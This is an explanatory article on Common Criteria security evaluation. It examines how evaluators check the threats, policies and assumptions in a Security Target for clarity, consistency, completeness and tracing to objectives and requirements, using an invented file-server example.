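# Threat completeness and internal consistency in Common Criteria evaluation

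## What a Security Target is and who checks it

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation (Common Criteria, or CC) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as operating systems, firewalls, smart cards and databases. Agencies of twelve governments contributed to its current version, among them the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also publish it as ISO/IEC 15408. A companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM, ISO/IEC 18045), contains the instructions evaluators follow.

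In a Common Criteria evaluation, a laboratory checks a product against a document about it, the Security Target (ST), which the product's developer normally writes. The laboratory first evaluates the ST itself and then checks whether the product meets it. A national or regional authority, which runs a set of rules and procedures known as a scheme, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. A buyer can read the certificate and the ST to decide whether the product suits the intended use.

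Two certified products may therefore have passed very different examinations. According to the introduction to Common Criteria (2022), the first of the standard's five parts, an evaluation is meaningful only in relation to the properties that the laboratory evaluated and the methods it used. Irrelevant properties or unsuitable methods can lead to "meaningless evaluation results".

Outside evaluation is useful because many owners of valuable data lack the expertise or resources to judge a product's protections, and do not want to rely on the developer's word alone. They need confidence that the protections are *sufficient*, meaning that they would counter the threats if they worked as claimed, and *correct*, meaning that they do work as claimed. Evaluators judge sufficiency by analysing the Security Target, and correctness by testing the product, reading its design documents and looking at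 how the developer builds it.

### What the document contains

The Target of Evaluation (TOE) is what the laboratory evaluates. It can be a whole product, several products together, or one part of a product, such as the cryptographic co-processor on a smart card's chip. Everything outside the TOE belongs to the operational environment, including the rest of the product when the TOE is only one part of it. Catalogues of certified products often give only the product's name, so a buyer has to read the Security Target to learn which parts were evaluated.

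The security problem definition (SPD) follows a description of the TOE and a statement of the standards it conforms to. It can contain threats, organizational security policies and assumptions, though a developer may omit some of these.

Common Criteria defines a threat as an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. One of the standard's examples is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who is paid to copy confidential files from a company network. Its examples of threat agents also include accidents, computer processes and users who make mistakes, so an agent need not be hostile or human.

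An organizational security policy (OSP) is a rule that the product or its environment must enforce, regardless of the threats. The organization that runs the environment, a legislature or a regulator can set it. For instance, a government might require all the products it uses to follow a national standard for generating passwords.

An assumption is a statement about the operational environment that evaluators accept as true without testing, such as that users will not write down their passwords. A developer can make assumptions only about the environment, because the product's own behaviour is what is being evaluated. The standard does not cover how the developer arrives at any of the entries in the problem definition, which it treats as axiomatic.

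The security objectives come next. They are short statements, in ordinary language, of what must be true for the problem to count as solved. The developer divides them between the product and its environment. This division matters because evaluators determine whether the product meets its own objectives, but not whether any real environment meets the others. This is partly because the standard is better suited to IT development than to guards and locks, and partly because assessing everything would cost too much.

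The developer then restates the product's objectives as security functional requirements (SFRs), using a catalogue of standard phrasings in the second part of the Common Criteria so that readers can compare Security Targets by different authors. In the "direct rationale" variant, the developer skips the product's objectives and links the requirements straight to the problem definition. Separate security assurance requirements set what evidence the evaluators must gather and how closely they must look. Ready-made packages of these have names such as EAL3 (evaluation assurance level 3).

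A developer can base a Security Target on a Protection Profile (PP), a reusable set of threats, objectives and requirements for a type of product, and claim conformance to it. ND iTC (2025), an international technical community for network devices, issued a PP for these devices in November 2025, with contributors from industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and universities.

### An invented Security Target for a file server

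Suppose a company wants a certificate for the file-server software it sells, and no Protection Profile is involved. Its Security Target has the following problem definition, shown with the objectives that address each entry. Objectives whose labels begin with OE are for the operational environment.

| Entry in the problem definition | Objective |
|---|---|
| **T1** (threat): an outsider reads files in transit | **O1**: the product encrypts network traffic |
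| **T2** (threat): a user reads another user's files | **O2**: the product controls access to files |
| **T3** (threat): a thief reads a stolen disk | **O3**: the product encrypts its disks |
| **P1** (policy): the server must log administrator actions | **O4**: the product logs administrator actions |
| **A1** (assumption): the server room is locked | **OE1**: the customer keeps the server room locked |
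| **A2** (assumption): administrators are competent and not hostile | **OE2**: the customer chooses and trains administrators accordingly |

The laboratory will test O1 to O4. It will assume that OE1 and OE2 hold, without inspecting customers' server rooms or interviewing their administrators. If a customer installs the software in an unlocked corridor, the certificate remains valid, but that customer cannot rely on it.

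### Who does what

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022) distinguishes four roles. The sponsor commissions the evaluation and is responsible for getting the evidence to the laboratory. The developer makes the product and supplies most of that evidence. The evaluator carries out the evaluation and reports the results. The evaluation authority runs the scheme, monitors the evaluator and issues the certificate.

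Different entities must fill these roles to prevent undue influence, except that the developer may also be the sponsor. The file-server company can therefore commission the evaluation of its own product against a Security Target that it wrote, but it cannot act as the evaluator. In some evaluations, for instance at EAL1, the developer might not take part, and the sponsor then hands over the product and produces the evidence.

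Before the formal work starts, the evaluator typically estimates how likely the evaluation is to succeed. During the work, evaluators may look at drafts informally, but only formally issued versions can support a verdict. Evaluators who find a problem or need clarification can write an observation report, and the developer can then revise the material. A Security Target may go through several versions before it passes.

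At the end, the evaluator sends the authority an evaluation technical report, which has to justify each verdict. The authority confirms or rejects the overall result. It also judges whether the evaluators showed enough technical competence, using criteria that the methodology lets the authority choose. The standard sets no requirements for schemes and leaves certification outside its scope, so schemes can differ in how closely their authorities examine a threat list.

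The written rules on evaluator competence are especially weak for Security Targets. ISO/IEC 19896-3, an international standard for evaluator competence, covers basic knowledge of the methodology but, according to Common Criteria, not the sector-specific knowledge that evaluating a Security Target typically requires. Whether a laboratory's staff know how thieves and intruders attack file servers therefore depends on the laboratory and the scheme that oversees it.

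The standard also advises the buyer to check carefully that the problem definition in the Security Target matches the buyer's own security problem, that the buyer's environment meets the objectives for the environment, and that the people who install and run the product follow the developer's guidance. If any of these conditions is not met, the buyer cannot rely on the certificate's assurance.

### Work units and verdicts

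The methodology divides the evaluator's job into work units, the smallest pieces of evaluation work. Each unit's instruction uses a verb with a fixed meaning, and two of these verbs matter most for a threat list. To *check* is to reach a verdict by a simple comparison that requires no evaluator expertise, while to *examine* is to reach a verdict by analysis that does require it.

For the file server, an evaluator can check that each label from T1 to A2 appears again beside an objective, but must examine whether disk encryption would defeat the thief in T3. The verb in a work unit is therefore a quick guide to how much judgement the result required.

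Evaluators assign verdicts to the requirements of the Common Criteria, not to the work units derived from them. Each verdict is *inconclusive* until it becomes *pass* or *fail*. For a pass, the evaluator must have completed the work units, be able to understand the evidence fully, and have found no obvious inconsistency in it. An inconsistency is obvious if the evaluator comes across it while doing the work; the methodology advises against a full consistency analysis of all the evidence for each work unit. The overall verdict is a pass only if every individual verdict is a pass, and a product cannot pass unless its Security Target has.

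All this describes a floor. The CEM defines the minimum that an evaluator must do, and a scheme may ask for more.

### Which editions apply

The member governments published the current text, CC:2022, and its methodology, CEM:2022, in November 2022. CC:2022 was the first major revision since version 3.1 Revision 5 in 2017. A separate document, Common Criteria (2025), now at version 1.2 or later, collects errors and interpretations, and the Common Criteria portal lists the latest version of the errata as mandatory.

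Version 3.1 is being phased out. Under the Common Criteria transition policy, the last day to start an ordinary evaluation under version 3.1 was 30 June 2024, but re-evaluations of products certified under it can begin up to two years after the initial certification. Security Targets under CC:2022 may also build on Protection Profiles certified under version 3.1 until 31 December 2027, so threat lists from those profiles can still be used in new certifications until then.

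Evaluations that claim "exact conformance", where the Security Target takes all its requirements from a Protection Profile and adds none, had a later deadline of 31 December 2025. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) considered even this deadline too early because the new profiles were late. It accepts such applications under version 3.1 for six months after the successor profile comes out.

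ISO and IEC issued new editions in May 2026. The foreword of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fifth edition of ISO/IEC 15408-1, has a short list of main changes:

- a review of the terminology;
- an alignment of the rules on claiming conformance to packages of requirements with the methodology;
- a more accurate specification of PP-Module Bases, the profiles on which add-on modules build;
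- corrections of mistakes.

None of the changes on that list affects the role of threats in the model. The methodology, ISO/IEC 18045, is harder to judge because the foreword to its fourth edition does not itemise the changes. That edition came out in the same month and under the same main title, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). According to the foreword, the revision included a review and update of the work units for each component, so the wording of a given work unit may now differ from that of 2022. On the CC Users Forum, fiona asked in *Documentation for ISO15408:2022* for a description of what had changed in ISO/IEC 15408. Another member replied that an updated technical report, ISO/IEC TR 22216, would list all the changes and should appear soon.

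### Five questions about a threat list

A reader of the file server's Security Target can ask five separate questions about the threats in it, and the sections below address them in turn.

One check is whether the threats are properly described. T1 is, because it has a threat agent (an outsider), an asset (files in transit) and an adverse action (reading them). An entry of just "network risks" would have none of these.

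Every threat, policy and assumption should be *traced* to an objective that addresses it, and every objective should be traced to at least one of them. If the company deleted O3, no objective would address the thief in T3. Sufficiency is part of the same check, since a link between a threat and an objective is of little use unless achieving the objective would counter the threat.

Under Common Criteria, a document is *internally consistent* if it contains no statements that readers can take to contradict each other. The list would be inconsistent if the company added a threat T4, in which an administrator snoops through users' private files, because T4 would contradict A2, under which administrators are not hostile.

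Whether it is *realistic* depends on how well it matches the conditions in which customers will use the product. Under A1, the server is in a locked room, but a small firm may keep it under a desk.

Is the list of threats also complete, with none missing that matters in the intended use? All three of the file server's threats are about reading files. None involves altering or destroying them, although the standard covers unauthorized modification and loss of use as well as disclosure. The list omits an intruder who encrypts every file and demands a ransom. Neither O1 nor O3 would stop him, because he could encrypt files that are already encrypted, and their owner would still lose the use of them.

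An evaluator can judge description, tracing and consistency largely from the Security Target itself. To judge realism and completeness, the evaluator also needs outside facts about where customers will run the software and who might attack it.

The standard's vocabulary makes the last question easy to confuse with tracing. Its first part defines "internally consistent" but has no entry for "complete". It does describe a problem definition as "completely covered" when each entry has at least one objective. The file server's problem definition meets this condition, and it would still do so if the company deleted T2 and T3 together with their objectives.

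## What evaluators check in the threat list itself

Evaluators judge the threat list under ASE_SPD.1, a component of the standard. ASE is the class of requirements for evaluating Security Targets, and SPD stands for security problem definition. The 2022 methodology divides the component into four work units, which fill little more than one of its 471 pages. Evaluators apply matching units to Protection Profiles.

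The four units are meant to determine that the security problem is "clearly defined". The evaluator needs only the Security Target as evidence. The units do not require the evaluator to read incident reports, study attacks on similar products or talk to customers.

### The four work units

Under work unit ASE_SPD.1-1, the evaluator checks that the security problem definition describes the threats. Because this is only a "check", the evaluator mostly just confirms that the document contains threats. A Security Target with an empty threat section fails, unless the developer derived all the objectives from policies and assumptions, in which case the work unit does not apply and counts as satisfied.

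Under the guidance to this unit, the evaluator looks for the threats that "must be countered" by the product or its environment, which most likely means just the threats the developer listed. The phrase could also be read to cover every threat the product would face in its intended use, which would make a missing threat grounds for a fail. That reading is hard to sustain, because nobody can find a missing threat by simple comparison when the only evidence is the document it is missing from. The first part of Common Criteria (2022) also uses a nearly identical phrase, threats "that are to be countered", in its general description of a problem definition.

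ASE_SPD.1-2 takes more judgement. The evaluator examines whether the developer has described every threat in terms of a threat agent, an asset and an adverse action. The file server's T1, T2 and T3 pass. "The server may lose data" fails because it names no agent. "A power failure corrupts the files" would pass because accidents count as agents.

"Hackers attack the server" is a borderline case because the word "attack" leaves it unclear what happens to the server. An adverse action is defined as one that affects a property from which the asset derives its value, so the evaluator could ask the developer whether the attack harms the secrecy, accuracy or availability of the server's files.

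Details about the attacker are optional. According to the guidance, threat agents "may be further described" by their expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. T1 passes whether its outsider is a student or an intelligence service. A buyer would want to know which, because encryption that stops a student may not stop an intelligence service.

The evaluator examines the policies under ASE_SPD.1-3. Each must be a rule or guideline that the product or its environment has to follow, and the developer must explain it clearly enough to be understood. According to the methodology, clear policies are "necessary to permit tracing security objectives to them". P1, which requires the server to log administrator actions, should pass, though an evaluator might ask whether opening a file counts as an action. "The server must comply with all applicable law" would probably fail, since nobody could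 tell which objectives enforce it. ASE_SPD.1-3 does not apply if all the objectives come from threats and assumptions.

The evaluator does not have to confirm that any organization has imposed the policy, or that the list includes every rule the intended customers must follow. Suppose hospitals buy the file server and the law requires them to log every access to patient records. P1 covers only administrators, so it would not meet that requirement, but it would still pass ASE_SPD.1-3.

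Finally, under ASE_SPD.1-4, the evaluator examines whether the problem definition describes the assumptions about the operational environment. The developer must explain each one in enough detail for consumers to decide whether their own environment matches it. According to the methodology, consumers who misunderstand an assumption may use the product where it will not work securely. A1 is easy to check because customers can tell whether their server room is locked. An assumption that "the environment provides adequate physical protection" is too vague and should fail. A2 falls between the two, since a customer may struggle to decide whether its administrators are "competent", and an evaluator could reasonably ask what training or experience the developer has in mind.

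This work unit does not apply to a Security Target without assumptions. If there are assumptions, the evaluator judges only whether buyers could compare them with their own environments. The verdict does not change if most buyers would find a mismatch, such as an unlocked server room.

### The axiomatic clause

The work units check only for clarity because clause 7.1.1 of Part 1 of the Common Criteria (CC) treats the security problem definition (SPD) as "axiomatic" and states that "the process of deriving the SPD falls outside the scope of the CC".

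An evaluation takes the security problem definition (SPD) as given, much as a mathematical proof starts from axioms it does not prove. If the product and its environment achieve all the objectives, Common Criteria allows the conclusion that the security problem "as defined in SPD" is solved. The file server's definition omits the ransomware attacker from the previous section, so the conclusion holds even if he can encrypt every file on the server.

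Read literally, the clause excludes only the process by which the developer arrived at the list, so one could argue that an evaluator may still judge whether the list is a good one. However, the four work units require evaluators to check only whether the entries are present and clear. An evaluator who wanted to fail a clear but incomplete list would have no work unit in ASE_SPD.1 to base the verdict on.

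A note directly below the clause warns that the usefulness of an evaluation's results "strongly depends on the quality of the SPD". It therefore advises whoever writes the SPD to spend significant resources and use well-defined processes to derive a good one, and points to ISO/IEC 15446 for guidance. ASE_SPD.1 contains no check that the developer followed this advice, so the same four work units apply whether a company spent six months on threat analysis or an afternoon.

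Other advice in the first part is also optional. For example, it recommends discussing the threats separately for each distinct domain of the environment when a product is physically spread out. A developer who discusses all the domains together can still pass ASE_SPD.1.

### Lists with few threats or none

Suppose the company rewrites its Security Target so that the only threat is a user who opens a colleague's file by mistake. The company deletes the other threats, the policy and both assumptions, along with their objectives. The remaining threat has an agent, an asset and an adverse action, so it passes ASE_SPD.1-1 and ASE_SPD.1-2. The work units for policies and assumptions no longer apply.

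The methodology sets no minimum number of threats and no minimum seriousness, and a developer can list only trivial threats and still choose a high assurance level. The developer has to explain why it chose its assurance requirements, but under Common Criteria any explanation is correct if it is coherent and neither it nor the requirements obviously conflict with the rest of the Security Target. "We wanted more confidence" might be enough. Any objection to the list would have to come from the scheme, which can ask for more than the methodology does, or from a buyer who reads the Security Target.

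A Security Target can also have policies and no threats. The company could replace T1 with the policy "the server must encrypt network traffic", T2 with "the server must control access to files" and T3 with "the server must encrypt its disks". The product and objectives O1 to O4 would stay the same. But with no threats, the evaluator would no longer apply the test of agent, asset and adverse action.

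Justifying a feature by a policy instead of a threat has legitimate uses. A developer who wants to sell to a government with a mandatory encryption standard has to meet that standard whatever the threats, so the policy explains the product's features more accurately than a threat written to justify them. The drawback is that the buyer learns what the product does but not whom it is supposed to stop, which makes missing threats harder to notice. A reader who sees "an outsider reads files in transit" may wonder about an outsider who alters them, but "the server must encrypt network traffic" is less likely to prompt that question.

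A Security Target containing only assumptions would be nearly pointless, because assumptions concern only the environment and the developer could not derive any objectives for the product from them. An interpretation of February 2001, included in the annotated edition of Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 2* (1999), covers a similar case, in which the environment deals with every threat and policy and the product has no objectives. The member governments considered this a valid use of a Security Target, although they thought that such a product would be "of questionable utility", and they left each scheme to decide whether to certify one.

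### The consistency check that disappeared

The same 1999 methodology, which the governments annotated with interpretations up to the end of 2003, contains an older and stricter version of these checks. Its component for threats, policies and assumptions was ASE_ENV.1, named after the "security environment", as developers then called this part of the document. Three of its five work units dealt with assumptions, threats and policies respectively, and the other two with the statement as a whole.

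Under ASE_ENV.1-4, the evaluator examined whether the statement was coherent, meaning that evaluators and consumers could understand its text and structure. Under ASE_ENV.1-5, the evaluator examined whether it was internally consistent. Common Criteria gave two examples of statements that were not:

- a threat in which the attack method is beyond the capability of the threat agent;
- a policy that the product "shall not be connected to the Internet", next to a threat from an Internet intruder.

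ASE_SPD replaced ASE_ENV sometime between the end of 2003 and November 2022, a period that includes version 3.1. The two texts differ in several ways.

| Point | ASE_ENV.1 (1999, annotated to 2003) | ASE_SPD.1 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A clear and consistent definition of the problem | A clear definition of the problem |
| Threat agent | Evaluator determines that the description covers expertise, resources and motivation | Developer may describe these |
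| Attack | Evaluator determines that the description covers method, vulnerabilities exploited and opportunity | Developer must describe an adverse action |
| Assumptions | About intended usage and about the environment | About the environment |
| Coherence | Separate work unit | No separate work unit |
| Internal consistency | Separate work unit | No separate work unit |

To judge whether an attack is within an attacker's capability, the evaluator needs to know the attacker's expertise and resources. The old methodology required the developer to describe them. Developers can now leave them out, so many current lists could not contain a contradiction between an attack and the attacker's abilities.

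The change to assumptions also removed some information about the threats. The old assumptions about intended usage had to cover things like the product's intended application and the potential value of the assets it would protect. For the file server, the developer would have had to indicate whether customers would store holiday photographs or merger plans. From that, a reader could infer a good deal about who might attack the server and how hard they would try.

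T4, the snooping administrator, contradicts A2. T4 has an agent, an asset and an adverse action, and it resembles one of the standard's own examples of a threat, a system administrator who violates user privacy. Under the old methodology, ASE_ENV.1-5 required the evaluator to look for such contradictions, and the developer would have had to correct the document before it could pass. ASE_SPD.1 contains no instruction to compare T4 with A2.

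An evaluator may still catch the contradiction under the general conditions for a pass, which exclude obvious inconsistencies and unclear evidence and now partly replace the two deleted units. With only seven entries in the list, a careful evaluator would probably notice that T4 and A2 conflict. But the evaluator no longer has to search for contradictions, which matters more in a long document where the conflicting entries are pages apart.

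The evaluator must still examine whether the security requirements are internally consistent, under ASE_REQ.2-18. In one of the methodology's examples, the product must delete information that is no longer needed and must also be able to return to an earlier state. These requirements conflict if the product has deleted the information it needs to go back. But this unit covers only the requirements, not the threats and assumptions behind them. The company could answer T4 with a requirement to encrypt each user's files so that administrators cannot read them. That requirement might be compatible with all the others, but T4 would still contradict A2.

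One of the remaining checks, ASE_REQ.2-17, does involve the threat list. The evaluator checks that the developer's explanation for choosing the assurance requirements does not obviously conflict with the rest of the Security Target. The methodology's example of a conflict is a threat list that includes very capable threat agents, combined with a level of vulnerability analysis that does not protect against them. This check depends on the optional details about attackers. The evaluator can compare the threat with the level of testing if T1 mentions a well-funded intelligence service, but has little to compare if it mentions only "an outsider".

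Evaluators did not check the threat list for completeness under the earlier ASE_ENV.1-5 either. That consistency check compared the entries in the document, and a missing threat cannot contradict anything, so the file server's list would have passed without ransomware. The 1999 methodology included "complete" among the aims of evaluating a Security Target, but it defined the word to mean that the security functions counter each threat and enforce each policy.

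The closest the old methodology came to checking completeness was in a different work unit, ASE_DES.1-6, on the general description of the product. The evaluator had to determine that this description did not mention threats that the rest of the document ignored. The evaluator would have had to object if the description advertised protection against ransomware and the threat list left it out, but not if the description didn't mention ransomware either.

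### Whether the lowest assurance level needs a problem definition

In the 1999 methodology, the requirements for evaluating a Security Target were the same at every assurance level. A developer who wanted only EAL1, the lowest level, still had to describe the security environment, and the evaluator still had to apply ASE_ENV.1.

That is no longer true under the current standard. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022), which defines the assurance levels, includes ASE_SPD.1 from EAL2 upwards but not in EAL1. EAL1 requires only a "limited ST", in which the developer can state the functional requirements without deriving them from threats, policies and assumptions. It is meant for buyers who want some confidence that a product works correctly but do not regard the threats as serious. Under these rules, the company could have certified its file server at EAL1 without giving any evidence that the threats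 to it were not serious.

The limited Security Target probably came from version 3.1. According to the foreword, the fifth part is based on sections of that version, and the 2022 revision replaced its "low assurance" Protection Profiles with direct rationale profiles. Direct rationale documents still contain a problem definition, but the description of EAL1 does not seem to reflect the change.

As a result, the 2022 text contradicted itself. EAL1 included the component ASE_REQ.1, under which the evaluator examines whether the requirements are suitable to meet each threat, but not the component that requires the developer to describe any threats. The fifth part also states that each level accounts for all dependencies between its components.

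The governments corrected this three years later. Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (version of 15 October 2025) contains a new table of assurance levels in which EAL1 includes ASE_SPD.1. The correction is mandatory. The only reason given is that the tables needed checking for correctness and consistency, which suggests that the governments were fixing a mistake rather than changing policy. In the document's revised table of dependencies, ASE_REQ.1 depends on ASE_SPD.1.

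The correction is not quite complete, because none of the fifteen entries on Part 5 changes the passage about a limited Security Target. A developer who reads only the description of EAL1 could still conclude that it needs no threats, policies or assumptions. The table is the better guide, because in a similar conflict over EAL6 and EAL7, Common Criteria treated the descriptive text as informal and the detailed requirements as what evaluators have to apply.

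An EAL1 Security Target therefore needs a problem definition again, though the exceptions in ASE_SPD.1 also apply at this level. The company could meet the requirement by listing policies without naming any threats.

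## How threats are traced to objectives and requirements

After finding the entries in the problem definition clear, the evaluator checks the developer's two-step argument that the product and its environment solve the problem. First, the objectives must address every threat, policy and assumption, which the evaluator judges under the component ASE_OBJ.2. Second, the security functional requirements (SFRs) must achieve the product's objectives, which the evaluator judges under ASE_REQ.2.

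Each step has a written argument, called a rationale, with two parts. The *tracing* is a set of links, such as "O3 traces to T3". The *justification* explains why a link holds, for instance that a thief without the key cannot read an encrypted disk. Under the methodology, links can be part of a justification but are not enough on their own, so a Security Target with a complete table of links but no explanations should fail.

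Both components seem to remain in the latest revision. They are still listed in the contents of the final draft of the 2026 methodology, which ISO (2025) put to a ballot in December 2025.

### From the problem definition to the objectives

ASE_OBJ.2 has six work units. Under ASE_OBJ.2-1, the evaluator checks that the Security Target contains objectives for both the product and its environment, and that a reader can tell them apart.

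The next two work units cover tracing. ASE_OBJ.2-2 requires every objective for the product to trace to at least one threat or policy, and ASE_OBJ.2-3 requires every objective for the environment to trace to at least one threat, policy or assumption. Product objectives cannot trace to assumptions. The evaluator "checks" these links, which takes no expertise.

The last three units work in the opposite direction. The evaluator "examines" the justification for each threat (ASE_OBJ.2-4), policy (ASE_OBJ.2-5) and assumption (ASE_OBJ.2-6). If no objective traces to one of them, the evaluator must assign a fail verdict.

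The links need not be one-to-one. OE1, the locked server room, is there because of A1, but the company could also trace it to T3, since a locked room makes it harder to steal a disk. Two or more objectives can also together counter one threat.

For each threat, the evaluator has to decide whether the objectives are *sufficient*. They are sufficient if the product and its environment, by achieving every objective that traces to the threat, would remove it, diminish it enough or mitigate its effects enough. The justification also has to show which of these three outcomes the developer is claiming. Later testing checks whether the product achieves its objectives.

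Part 1 of the Common Criteria gives examples of removing, diminishing and mitigating a threat. A developer can remove a threat by taking away the attacker's ability to carry out the action, or diminish it by making the attack require more expertise. Mitigation includes frequent back-ups, spare copies and insurance. If the company had listed a ransomware attacker as a threat, it could have addressed that threat with an objective to back up the files often, even though back-ups would not stop the attack.

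ASE_OBJ.2-4 sets no threshold for "sufficiently", which leaves much to the evaluator's judgement. The threat may not provide a threshold either, since T1 does not specify the outsider's skill or resources.

An evaluator could still reasonably ask the company to rewrite two of the file server's objectives. O3 specifies that the product encrypts its disks but not where it keeps the key. If the key is on the same disk, the thief can read the files even though the product has achieved O3. O2 describes the product as one that "controls access to files", which would be true of a server that lets every user read everything.

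The evaluator must also decide whether each objective is *necessary* for the threats it traces to. An objective is necessary if achieving it helps remove, diminish or mitigate the threat. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning, since two objectives can each be necessary even if either would have been enough alone. The test mainly catches false links, such as a claim that logging administrator actions (O4) stops an outsider from reading network traffic.

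The same rules apply to policies and assumptions. The objectives that trace to P1 must be enough to enforce it, and those that trace to A1 must be enough to uphold it. Each objective must also contribute to enforcing the policy or upholding the assumption it traces to.

### How short a justification can be

When an objective only states the intent to prevent a particular threat, the developer still has to justify the link, but Common Criteria allows a justification as short as "Security Objective X directly counters Threat Y". The methodology has equivalent sentences for policies and assumptions.

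In a worked example in the first part of the standard, threat T17 is that an attacker reads confidential information in transit between A and B. Objective OT12 is that the product keeps all information transmitted between A and B confidential. The whole demonstration is "T17 is directly countered by OT12".

A short explanation is adequate here because the objective is almost the threat in reverse, and a longer one would add nothing. Similarly, "OE1 directly upholds A1" is enough for the file server, because OE1 requires the customer to keep the server room locked and A1 assumes that it is locked.

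The short form makes the first step easy to satisfy. A developer can write each objective as the prevention of a threat, which makes the objectives sufficient almost by definition. The company could replace O3 with "the product prevents anyone who steals a disk from reading it". This resolves the worry about the key, since a product that kept the key on the disk would not achieve the new objective. But the objective doesn't specify how the product prevents the reading. The developer has to answer that difficult question in the second step, when describing what the product does.

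An evaluator should not accept the short form for every link. In the original versions, O3 is about encryption and T3 is about theft, so the company would need at least a sentence explaining why a thief cannot get the key.

### From the objectives to the requirements

In the second step, the developer restates the product's objectives as functional requirements from the standard's catalogue. They do not restate the two objectives for the environment as requirements.

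Suppose the company chooses four requirements for O1 to O4. The codes are the catalogue's names for its components.

| Objective | Requirement |
|---|---|
| **O1**: the product encrypts network traffic | FCS_COP.1 (cryptographic operation), for network traffic |
| **O2**: the product controls access to files | FDP_ACC.1 (access control) |
| **O3**: the product encrypts its disks | FCS_COP.1 again, for disks |
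| **O4**: the product logs administrator actions | FAU_GEN.1 (audit data generation) |

A real Security Target would contain more requirements than this. The developer can use the same component twice, as here, if the two versions differ.

Most of the work units in ASE_REQ.2 concern the requirements themselves, such as whether the developer has defined the terms in them and filled in the blanks correctly. The evaluator tests the requirements against the product objectives in ASE_REQ.2-16, examining whether a product that satisfies all the requirements traced to an objective would achieve it. Each of those requirements must also contribute to the objective. If no requirement traces to an objective, the evaluator must assign a fail.

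If the company filled in FAU_GEN.1 so that the server recorded only administrator logins, the requirement would still trace and contribute to O4, but it would not be sufficient, because administrators do many other things. The evaluator should fail the Security Target until the company widens the requirement.

ASE_REQ.2-16 does not include the one-line rationale that the methodology offers for objectives, so an evaluator has more reason to expect a real argument at this step. This is also the first step where an objective that only restates a threat must be compared with a description of the product.

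There is a small gap in checking the opposite direction, from requirements to objectives. Under the first part of the standard, each requirement should trace to at least one objective, so that none is spurious. In the November 2022 text, however, no work unit in ASE_REQ.2 requires the evaluator to look for a requirement that traces to none. ASE_REQ.2-16 starts from the objectives, so a requirement with no links would never come up. Common Criteria issued mandatory errata in October 2025, with more than a hundred pages on the methodology, and a reader who relies on the exact wording of a work unit should check them for corrections.

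### Dependencies and conflicts between requirements

Some requirements in the catalogue are of little use without others. The catalogue records these relationships as *dependencies*. If component A depends on component B, a Security Target that contains A must also contain B or a stronger version of B, or else explain why it does not.

Under ASE_REQ.2-15, the evaluator checks that when one security requirement depends on another, the security target either includes the second requirement or justifies leaving it out. The developer can argue that the missing requirement would not be useful or that the environment deals with the matter. Part 1 of the standard also allows the developer to explain that other requirements in the security target do the same job in another way. For example, if the logging requirement depended on one for a reliable clock, the developer could include the clock requirement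 or explain that the customer's network supplies the time.

According to Common Criteria, dependencies between requirements make it "much harder" for an author to overlook necessary ones, which improves the completeness of the Security Target. The evaluator can check for these omissions by comparing the document with an external catalogue of requirements. But this check covers only requirements that follow from ones the developer has already chosen. The evaluator has no similar catalogue of threats, in which listing a stolen disk would oblige the developer to consider a tampered one.

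The requirements must also be internally consistent. Under ASE_REQ.2-18, the evaluator checks all requirements, both functional and assurance, and determines that they do not conflict where different ones apply to the same events, data or tests. The methodology's examples of conflicts include requiring that a cryptographic algorithm's design be kept secret while also requiring an open source review, and having one access rule allow a user to do something that another forbids.

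In a subtler example, the product must log who did what, let certain users read the logs, and make some actions unobservable to other users. These requirements conflict if the people who are not supposed to see an action can read the log of it. The company would have this problem if it promised its users privacy from administrators while giving administrators the full log.

### Security Targets without product objectives

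In a direct-rationale Security Target, the developer leaves out the product's objectives and traces the requirements directly to the threats and policies. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) has one assurance package for direct-rationale Protection Profiles and another for standard ones.

Evaluators use ASE_OBJ.1 and ASE_REQ.1 for these documents. ASE_OBJ.1 covers only the objectives for the environment, which must each trace to at least one entry and together be sufficient to uphold the assumptions. Under ASE_REQ.1-15, the evaluator checks whether the requirements are sufficient to counter each threat, given any relevant policies and assumptions, and whether each requirement contributes. ASE_REQ.1-16 applies a similar test to policies. *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a slide deck from the evaluation laboratory atsec, lists the rationales in both components as additions in the new edition, which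 suggests that this argument was thinner under version 3.1.

For the file server, T3 would trace directly to the requirement for disk encryption, and O3 would disappear. The developer would no longer be tempted to write an objective that only restates the threat, because the threat has to be connected to something specific that the product does. However, although a "descriptive justification" is required, the one-line formula "SFR X directly counters Threat Y" is again enough in simple cases.

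Unlike ASE_REQ.2, ASE_REQ.1-15 has an explicit rule that each security requirement must trace to at least one threat or policy. It also instructs the evaluator to assign a fail if any threat has no security requirement traced to it. Read literally, this would fail a Security Target that relies only on a locked room to counter disk theft, although the same arrangement could pass under ASE_OBJ.2. The instruction is probably a drafting error or applies only to threats that the product is supposed to counter, because the Common Criteria requirement it interprets also counts objectives for the environment.

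### Deleting a threat from the file server

The file server's problem definition has six entries (T1, T2, T3, P1, A1 and A2), and six objectives address them. Suppose the company has fixed the wording of O2 and O3 and justified every link properly. The table below gives the verdict under ASE_OBJ.2 after various changes to the document.

| Change | Entries | Objectives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
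| None | 6 | 6 | Pass |
| Delete O3 | 6 | 5 | Fail, because no objective traces to T3 |
| Delete T3 | 5 | 6 | Fail, because O3 traces to nothing |
| Delete T3 and O3 | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| Delete T1, T2 and T3 with O1, O2 and O3 | 3 | 3 | Pass |

If the company deletes O3, the theft threat T3 is still listed but no objective counters it. Evaluators are better placed to catch this omission than any other. The company could avoid failing by tracing T3 to OE1 instead, arguing that thieves cannot reach a disk in a locked room. The evaluator would then have to judge whether a locked door is sufficient.

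If the company deletes T3 and keeps O3, O3 no longer traces to any threat or policy. The methodology does not explicitly assign a fail here, as it does in the previous case, but an objective "must" trace to at least one threat or policy, so the evaluator cannot pass ASE_OBJ.2-2.

Deleting both fixes the problem, because every remaining entry has an objective and every remaining objective has an entry. The company also deletes the requirement for disk encryption, which leaves three requirements for three product objectives, so the second step passes too. The product might still encrypt its disks, in which case the evaluators have no claim about disk encryption to test, or it might have stopped encrypting them.

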